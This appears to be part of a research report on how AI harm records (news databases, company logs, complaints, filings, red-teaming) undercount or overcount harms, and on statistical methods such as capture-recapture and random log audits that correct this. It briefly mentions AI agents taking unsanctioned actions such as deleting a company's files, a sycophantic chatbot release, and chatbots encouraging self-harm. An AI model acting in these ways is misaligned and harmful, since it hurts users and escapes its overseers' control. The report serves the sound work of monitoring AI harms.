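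The 4,400 figure is probably too low because victims may not realise that a video was fake. The 62,000 figure includes scams that involved no deepfake. The last estimate multiplies 62,000 by 20, so it has the same problem. The multiplier also comes from surveys of mass-market fraud from 2005 to 2017, which may not apply to deepfake scams.

Complaints about investment fraud rose by about half, but nobody knows how many people scammers approached. If attempts doubled while victims rose by half, each attempt became less likely to succeed. The researchers suspect something like this happened but decline to classify the harm. They suggest estimating how many people are at risk of voice-clone fraud by combining census data on age with survey data on exposure to scams. That would supply the denominator for a victimization rate, but the number of victims would be as hard to establish as it is for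 deepfakes.

The cyberattack figures, which come from a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon, conflict. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, and the organisations that send Verizon data change every year. In the second period, 96% of recorded incidents at large firms were breaches, presumably because firms deal with failed attacks themselves. None of the sources separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so the researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks did.

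The harms of police face recognition can't be fully counted because nobody keeps a full inventory of the searches, most of which state and local police carry out. The known wrongful arrests are the ones that led to a lawsuit or a news story.

Self-driving crashes are therefore classifiable because the law requires companies to report them and the industry likes to publicise its mileage, not because of how severe they are. The researchers worry that people will use an "unclassifiable" label as an excuse to do nothing, when it may only mean that the records are poor.

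### Ten harms in five sources

The table extends the comparison to ten kinds of harm. "Over" means a harm is more likely to enter a source than most harms are, or tends to produce several records per case. "Under" means it is less likely to enter. A dagger (†) marks a cell backed by published data, though the data rarely show how large the distortion is. The other cells are inferences from how the source works.

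| Harm | User reports | News databases | Company logs | Company disclosures | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Under: drivers may not mention that driver assistance was on | Over†: deaths make news | Over†: connected cars send crash data | Over†: the law requires crash reports | Nearly absent: most tests use only text |
| Self-harm | Under†: 11 of 185 reports to a support group mention suicidal thoughts | Over†: AIM had 77 entries for three cases | Over†: companies search for explicit wording | Under†: most chatbot makers seldom disclose unsafe use | Over†: a standard test topic, but rare in real chats |
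| Delusion and dependence | Under†: people who lose insight seldom report it | Under†: about 2% of AIID incidents | Under: separate chats hide a slow build-up | Under†: most chatbot makers seldom disclose over-reliance | Under†: most test-makers study single exchanges |
| Sexual deepfakes | Under†: few victims tell the police | Over: the stories are sensational and easy to explain | Under†: known "nudify" tools run on open models | Over† for child abuse images, because of one company's scan; nearly absent for adults | Under: most tests use only text |
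| Fraud | Under†: about 5% of victims complain | Under†: 21 entries, against 4,400 complaints that mention AI | Under: logs show the scammer's request, not the victims | Under†: developers seldom mention misuse | Over: scam requests are easy to write as prompts |
| Discrimination in automated decisions | Nearly absent: few people know that software decided | Under: cases tend to surface through lawsuits | Nearly absent: nothing marks a refusal as unfair | Under†: filings omit the risk in over half of incidents | Under: most tests examine chatbots |
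| Privacy leaks | Under: victims seldom learn of a leak | Under: there is no story until someone finds the data | Under: leaked text looks like other text | Under†: filings omit the risk in over half of incidents | Over: testers can extract data without a victim |
| Cyber misuse | Nearly absent: victims can't see the attacker's tools | Under†: one or two AIID matches a year for large financial firms | Over†: companies look for hackers | Over†: filings name this risk more often than most | Over†: experts rank prompt injection first, incident records twelfth |
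| Unsanctioned agent actions | Under: confidentiality agreements silence employees | Under†: databases lack the agent's activity logs | Over†: logs can reveal break-ins that victims missed | Over†: new policies ask for these events | Over†: testers try to provoke them |
| Slow social harms | Nearly absent: no single victim can complain | Under†: about 4% of AIID incidents | Nearly absent: no single chat contains the harm | Nearly absent†: filings omit the risk in 98% of incidents | Nearly absent: tests are too short |

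Thirty of the 50 cells have data. Discrimination and privacy have only one such cell each, and slow social harms have two, so there is the least evidence for some of the harms that are probably missed most often.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla was the deployer named most often in the AIID, with 39 incidents to Facebook's 36 and Google's 28. Far more people use Facebook or Google than drive a Tesla, so the press probably notices physical injuries from crashes more readily than online harms. But Tesla's cars may also do more harm per user.

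Morrin and colleagues' study may have received few reports of suicidal thoughts partly because its checklist for relatives and friends didn't include them. The checklist did include deaths, anxiety and delusions, but relatives and friends would have had to mention suicidal thoughts unprompted.

Li and colleagues looked at which tools offenders had used to make sexual deepfakes. Where they could identify a tool that makes fake nudes, it ran on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, whose use generally leaves no company log.

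Agent actions are hard to study in the news databases even when the databases include the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack activity logs, system details and information about the agent's tools. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the AIID has optional labels for autonomy and causes, while AIM has no explicit equivalent. A researcher can learn from an entry that an agent deleted a company's files, but often not what instructions it had or which step went wrong.

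### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the same categories to sort model cards, 967 risks from research frameworks, and 869 AIID incidents. The model cards, which are notes that developers publish with a model, came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' risks | AIID incidents |
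|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned, compared with 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% compared with 24%). Developers can observe these problems while testing a model, whereas a scam depends on how someone else later uses the model. Anyone can publish on Hugging Face, so the model cards don't specifically represent large AI companies, and many developers copy their risk section from another card.

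A harm can make up a large share of a database and still be badly undercounted. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of AIID incidents in Rao and colleagues' analysis, yet the database had only 21 entries on deepfake investment scams in a year with at least 4,400 relevant complaints.

Securities filings have a different bias from model cards. They cover most system failures but almost no harms to society at large, with coverage of fraud in between. *Whose Risks Count?* found that in 42% of fraud incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. The study attributes this to the loss falling mostly on the victims. For example, Meta rarely has to pay when a deepfake advertisement on Facebook cheats someone.

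The same study shows how much a column can depend on a few companies. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant risk in 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta. Tesla's filings warn about its driver-assistance systems, while those of Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly leave out unsafe use of their chatbots. A count of disclosed risks therefore makes unsafe driving look like a bigger problem than unsafe chatbot use, partly because Tesla discloses more of its risks.

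### Harms that are weak in every column

Three rows have no "over" in any column: delusion and dependence, discrimination in automated decisions, and slow social harms. Combining all five sources would still rank these harms near the bottom, however common they are.

Slow social harms make up few recorded incidents, even though the press often covers them. Half of the articles in Allaham and colleagues' study of AI risks discussed societal effects, but only 4% of AIID incidents fall under socioeconomic and environmental harm. The categories don't match exactly, but much of the gap probably arises because an article about a trend describes no incident. Richards and colleagues add that databases are likely to exclude harms that nobody has yet properly described or investigated.

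Discrimination is more likely to be recorded when people can see it. One of the AIID's early entries is about a Google image search for "CEO" that showed 11 rows of men before the first woman, who was a Barbie doll. Anyone could repeat that search and share the picture, but someone refused a loan has nothing comparable to share.

Dependence also takes time to develop. In Morrin and colleagues' study, 64 reports gave a duration of chatbot use, and the median was 12 months, far longer than a single test or chat can cover.

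Li and colleagues mention the secret use of AI at school or work as another harm that people have reason to hide. A student who cheats with a chatbot won't report it, nor will a consultant who passes off its work as their own. The teacher or client they deceive may never find out.

A harm could also be missing from every column because it is rare. Rao and colleagues regard researchers' attention to social harms as forward-looking because these harms take longer to develop, but a list of imagined risks can't show that the harms are happening. A low count doesn't show that a harm is rare either. The Dutch benefits scandal, for example, has only a single entry.

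### When sources feed one another

OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning became both an entry in the AIID and an input to the estimate of undesired replies. The log estimate, the database and the research paper all suggest a very large problem, but much of their agreement comes from a single measurement by one company.

Such links between sources are common. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AIID and AIM probably draw on much of the same news. *The Agent Incident Registry* explains that another widely used collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, consists of AIID records with new labels. Verizon's latest breach report uses data from Anthropic on 793 "threat actors" who misused Claude, so its account of how criminals use AI partly repeats what Anthropic found in its own logs. The articles by Booth and Futurism about GPT-5 describe the same 120 prompts.

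Copying greatly weakens the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose a source shows a rise 80% of the time when a harm is really increasing and 20% of the time when it isn't. One source showing a rise then multiplies the odds of a real increase by four. The effect of a second source that agrees depends on where it gets its information:

| Second source | Both multiply the odds by |
|---|---|
| Works independently | 16 |
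| Copies the first source half the time | 6 |
| Always copies the first source | 4 |

Counts from different sources can also rise together because the same thing affects them, even if the sources don't copy each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that public attention can create a false link between AI use and the AIID's incident count. Publicity after a death could likewise lead to more complaints to regulators, more news stories and more searches of company logs in the same month.

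A product that attracts heavy coverage can dominate the incident count even when the count pools several databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* combines three databases and cautions that one product can generate many incidents and that the databases may record related events separately.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when their errors have different causes, as with police records and hospital admissions for knife crime. Few AI harms have two such sources. For dependence and slow social harms, most existing sources record a case only when there is a distinct event or someone complains, so a lack of reports across them is very weak evidence that the harm is rare.

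## Methods for correcting skewed counts

Every method for correcting a skewed count requires information from outside the count, such as the number of people exposed, a second list of cases or a random sample. Most of these methods are decades old, but researchers have tried few of them on AI harms.

### Asking a question that has a denominator

To answer "Are chatbots becoming more dangerous?", an analyst must first decide who is at risk, from what, and what to divide the count by. Mengesha and colleagues therefore have analysts fill in a template: "Among [subjects] that [have this exposure], how many [events] per [period]?" They adapted the idea from evidence-based medicine. For self-harm, they consider conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many per calendar year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behavior, or fails to discourage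 them.

The wording of a question determines which cases are counted. Searching a database for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would turn up few exact matches but many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or teenagers who survived. If partial matches greatly outnumber exact ones, the question may be too narrow.

The template also requires a denominator, which analysts usually have to piece together from other figures. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, and roughly 18% of them, or 153 million, were in the United States. ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic was a little over 60%, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated that all chatbots together had about 243 million weekly users in the United States. If 0.15% of those users showed signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated for its own users, that is about 365,000 people a week.

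Each step adds error. For example, 243 million is about seven in ten Americans of all ages, so the figure probably counts people twice if they use two chatbots. Double counting matters less for a trend if it stays about the same from year to year.

### When a constant bias cancels out

A trend in recorded cases is accurate as long as the inclusion probability stays the same, even if the source misses 98% of cases. Mengesha and colleagues add that the measurement protocol must also stay fixed, so an analyst can't switch databases or search terms halfway through.

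Suppose the real number of cases rises from 10,000 to 15,000, an increase of 50%:

| What happens to reporting | Share recorded | Recorded cases | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2%, then 2% | 200, then 300 | +50% |
| Publicity brings in more reports | 2%, then 3% | 200, then 450 | +125% |
| The harm stops being news | 2%, then 1% | 200, then 150 | −25% |

A shift of one percentage point can make a growing problem look like a shrinking one. Better detection has the same effect as publicity.

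Analysts can sometimes correct for changes in how harms are detected or reported. A company with a new classifier can also run it on a sample of last year's conversations, so that both years are measured the same way. For complaints, an analyst can track a problem that should not have changed, much as sunburn reports revealed a general rise in vaccine reporting. If complaints about chatbot billing rise as fast as complaints about delusions, people may just be complaining more. This check won't detect publicity that increases only complaints about delusions.

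Annual comparisons also hide short episodes. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted about a week, so a comparison of 2024 with 2025 could easily miss it.

### Estimating missing cases from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. For incidents, an entry on the first list serves as the mark. Suppose one list has 400 cases, another has 300, and 150 are on both. The first list contains half of the cases on the second, so it probably contains about half of all cases:

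estimated total = 400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800

The lists contain 550 different cases between them, so the estimate implies another 250 that neither recorded.

This reasoning works only if a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two databases that rely on the same English-language news break that condition, because both tend to pick up the biggest stories. In this example there really are 800 cases:

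| | Big stories | Small stories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| On the first list | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| On the second list | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| On both | 168 | 29 | 197 |

The lists are as long as before but overlap more, so the estimate drops to about 610. An analyst who could separate big stories from small ones could do the calculation for each group and recover roughly the right answer, but this corrects only for differences the analyst can see.

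Cases with no chance of being on either list are a worse problem. Suppose 800 more people suffer the same harm in places that no English-language journalist covers. The numbers in the table would not change, so the estimate would miss all 800 people. It would miss the applicants refused by the postcode model for the same reason.

Poor matching pushes the estimate up instead. If an analyst recognises only 120 of the 150 shared cases, the estimate rises from 800 to 1,000. Matches between AI incident databases could easily be missed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that the AIID and AIAAIC store different fields for each incident, and AIAAIC also accepts "controversies", some of which the AIID would never list. An estimate from news databases is therefore not a guaranteed minimum, because bad matching can raise it by more than shared sources lower it.

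Both problems arise in research on deaths at sea. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that existing records contain 62–81% of deaths but only 53–72% of fatal incidents, because larger disasters are more likely to be reported. Its model accounts for severity, though some dependence between the reporting channels may remain. The paper also warns that the measured overlap will be too small if the database lists only the first few sources for each event.

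### The dispute over trafficking estimates

The method has had critics for nearly two centuries, and its use to estimate human trafficking renewed the argument. The Home Office estimated that the UK had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims in 2013, and the estimate became part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act of 2015. Police, charities, local councils and others had identified 2,744 people. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) reproduces the data, which show only 221 of those people on more than one list. The estimate of at least 7,000 unidentified victims depends on that small overlap.

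Whitehead and colleagues argued in 2019 that the assumptions were unsound and the results fragile, and the researchers who ran the main trafficking studies replied. For example, if the police refer victims to a charity, the two lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low, but if victims who trust a charity avoid the police, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

With three or more lists, analysts can model some of these links. But as Binette and Steorts explain, every model still relies on an assumption about how the people on no list relate to the people on at least one list, and that assumption cannot be tested with the data. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), which grew out of the UK estimate, acknowledges that there is no known true figure to check the results against.

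Supporters reply that surveys can't reach most victims, so this is often the only method available. Researchers can also partly check the model. For instance, they know how many victims are on the police list, so they can see how well the other lists would have predicted that number. But this tests the model only on victims whom at least one organisation had met, and the dispute is about those whom none had met.

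### Capture-recapture on AI records

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture on AI incident databases. The closest, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from its logs. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions while a separate program kept the true count, and repeatedly shut down the software that carried two of the logs so that both lost records in the same outage.

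With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 valid runs. The estimates were too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Adding a record of what the agents had changed, which did not depend on the failed software, raised the score to 269 of 277. (Another 23 runs failed checks on the experiment itself. Counting them all as misses gives 269 of 300.)

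Two news databases resemble the two logs because both databases miss harms that the press doesn't report. It would be much better to pair the AIID with a list from hospitals, courts or insurers than with AIM. People in different positions notice different things. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers helped find others.

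However, adding a third record doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning.

### Pooling individual reports about one system

Organisations that receive complaints often handle them one at a time. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint to the bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from such patterns. They propose aggregated individual reporting, which would collect reports in order to find patterns.

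Each reporting scheme would cover one system, such as a bank's loan model. Anyone affected by that system could report a bad experience, and an administrator would combine the reports over time and act if they revealed a problem. For a chatbot, that might mean restoring the previous version. This is narrower than an incident database, which mixes stories about thousands of systems and so is of little use for learning how any one of them behaves.

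Who runs a reporting scheme affects what it can learn, fix and publish. A company that runs its own scheme knows when it changed the model and can fix a fault, but it can also keep the findings quiet. A charity could publish them, but it would see little beyond the reports and might run out of money. A business customer falls between the two, since it can change how its staff use a product and press the supplier to improve it.

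Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, to their knowledge, no public scheme of this kind for AI was in mainstream use. The closest real case is a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing up appointments. Researchers grouped the comments and found types of error that might endanger patients. They analysed the comments retrospectively and did not adjust for some clinicians reporting more readily than others.

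### Finding groups that report more than expected

A related statistical test looks for groups that file more than their share of reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. Disproportionality analysis, by contrast, compares reports only with other reports. The result is a minimum for the group's relative risk, meaning its harm rate divided by the average:

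relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ b

Here b is an upper limit on the group's number of reports per real case, divided by the average number. Suppose a group makes up 20% of loan applicants and 35% of complainants, which is 1.75 times its share of applicants. If b is 1.25, the group's rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The test can run after every new report, with a threshold that accounts for repeated checking and the number of groups. It could in principle expose the postcode model, because refused applicants would only have to report the refusal and give their postcode, without needing to know that it was unfair.

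Dai and colleagues first tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They set it to flag groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, and it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version of the test. That is fast, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

The study had no data on real complaints about mortgage refusals, so it simulated complaints using 2019 records from three large US lenders. It counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. When the threshold for identifying a group was 1.2 times its expected share of complaints, the first group identified had suffered this harm at 1.5 to 1.7 times the average rate, depending on the test and on who complained.

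The test's weak point is b, the number of reports a group files per wrongful refusal relative to the average. Even when every refused applicant complained, b was 2.3 for one group, because many of its complaints came from people with heavy debts. With b that high, a group with 1.75 times its share of reports might have a relative risk of only 0.76, so the test could not show that the group faced above-average risk. In one simulation where people with heavy debts complained most, the first group identified had a true risk only 1.05 times the average.

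The method also needs each group's share of users. American lenders have to publish data on applicants, but outsiders rarely have similar data on a chatbot's users. Organised campaigns could also distort the results, just as angry crowds flood films and restaurants with bad reviews.

### Random audits of company logs

Researchers can look for harm in a random sample instead of waiting for reports. This lets them set the inclusion probability themselves. If an outside auditor reads a random one in every 10,000 conversations, each harmful conversation the auditor finds represents about 10,000 harmful conversations, however dull or embarrassing it is.

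If 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random should find about ten harmful ones. From that count, the auditor could estimate that the true rate is between roughly 0.05% and 0.18%. Reading all 10,000 at two minutes each would take one person about eight weeks. Like a safety test, an audit of that size would usually miss much rarer harms.

The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations came close to such an audit, but Anthropic staff took part and software read the conversations. The main obstacles to a fully independent audit would be cost, privacy and access. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US standards agency NIST, collected the difficulties that practitioners described at three workshops and in 87 papers.

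Cost came up repeatedly, especially where people have to check the software's judgements. Qualified staff are also hard to find. Privacy problems are harder to solve with money. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. Even timestamps can help identify a user. Companies can release summaries instead, but summaries protect users by leaving out detail that an auditor may need.

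Companies also have reasons to refuse access. The NIST report mentions trade secrets, legal exposure and weak incentives to share information. If an auditor depends on the company's goodwill, the company may remove cases before handing over the sample, which makes the inclusion probability unknown again. A random audit therefore needs a rule that lets the auditor, not the company, draw the sample.

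### Repeated surveys and active follow-up

If researchers ask a sample of the population the same questions in the same way each year, errors caused by the wording should largely cancel in the trend. Repeated surveys already help estimate denominators, such as how many people use chatbots for health information. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from December 2025 in which 32% of American adults had done so, twice the share of a year earlier.

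Surveys need large samples to track rare harms. If 1% of people suffer a harm in a year, a survey of 2,000 will find about 20 such people. A rise to 30 the next year could easily be chance. With 10,000 respondents, the same proportional rise would be from 100 to 150, which would rarely happen by chance.

Pop-up questions inside an app are cheaper, but they share a problem with volunteered reports because users choose whether to respond. A participant in the NIST workshops expected most users to ignore the questions and only unhappy ones to answer.

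Active follow-up means enrolling a group of exposed people and contacting all of them at intervals, as the eye-drop company did by phone. Researchers could recruit several thousand new users of a companion chatbot, along with similar people who don't use one, and ask both groups every month about sleep, friendships and time spent alone. This method suits dependence and other slow harms that never produce an event to report. Questioning relatives would also help.

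Follow-up is slow and expensive, and the people who become most unwell may be the first to stop answering. Rao and colleagues list the burden of long-term tracking among the barriers to monitoring. Another workshop participant complained that organisations can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from human-subjects rules. By then the company may have replaced the model.

### Testing how much bias a ranking can withstand

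When none of these data are available, an analyst can still work out how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose a database has 200 scams and 50 cases of dependence on a chatbot. Dependence is really the more common harm if:

share of scams recorded ÷ share of dependence cases recorded > 200 ÷ 50 = 4

If the database records 8% of scams, 2,500 scams actually occurred. If it records 2% of dependence cases, there were just as many of those, and if it records a smaller share, dependence was more common than scams.

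The next step is to ask whether a fourfold difference in recording is plausible. Reporting rates in drug safety often differ by more than that, so a ranking with a gap of only four to one shows very little about which harm is more common. In the AIID, malicious use accounts for 22% of incidents and over-reliance for 2%, so their order would reverse if malicious use were more than eleven times as likely to be recorded. That difference is larger but still plausible, because malicious use makes headlines while over-reliance develops in private.

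The same approach works for capture-recapture. In the example with 150 shared cases, the estimate of 250 unseen cases assumes that the lists are independent. If being on one list triples the odds of being on the other, there are 750 unseen cases and the total is 1,300, not 800. Theodoro tried this after seeing the results of the experiment, allowing the odds to be up to 1.5 times as high, and the resulting ranges contained the true count in 271 of 277 runs.

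Mengesha and colleagues have applied a version of this method to AI harms. For chatbots and self-harm, they guessed that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values from those ranges. The trend was "mitigating" in 59% of the draws, "unclassifiable" in 32% and "escalating" in 10%, which is much less reassuring than the single label "mitigating". The calculation treats the errors in the two years being compared as unrelated. If the same error affects both years, it should cancel out, and the trend is more certain than these figures suggest.

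Sensitivity analysis doesn't correct the count, and its results are limited by the range of biases the analyst is willing to consider. The table shows what each method can and can't correct.

| Method | Distortion it can repair | Distortion it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Precise question with a denominator | Growth in use that looks like growing danger | Reporting that changes between periods |
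| Capture-recapture | Cases that independent lists miss by chance | Cases that no list could include |
| Aggregated individual reporting | Patterns hidden among separate complaints | Unknown differences in who reports |
| Random log audit | Harm that flags and complaints miss | Harm that leaves no trace in a log |
| Repeated survey | Silence from victims who never complain | Harms that are rare or that victims don't recognise |
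| Active follow-up | Slow harms with no single event | Loss of the worst-affected participants |
| Sensitivity analysis | False confidence in a ranking or trend | The missing cases themselves |
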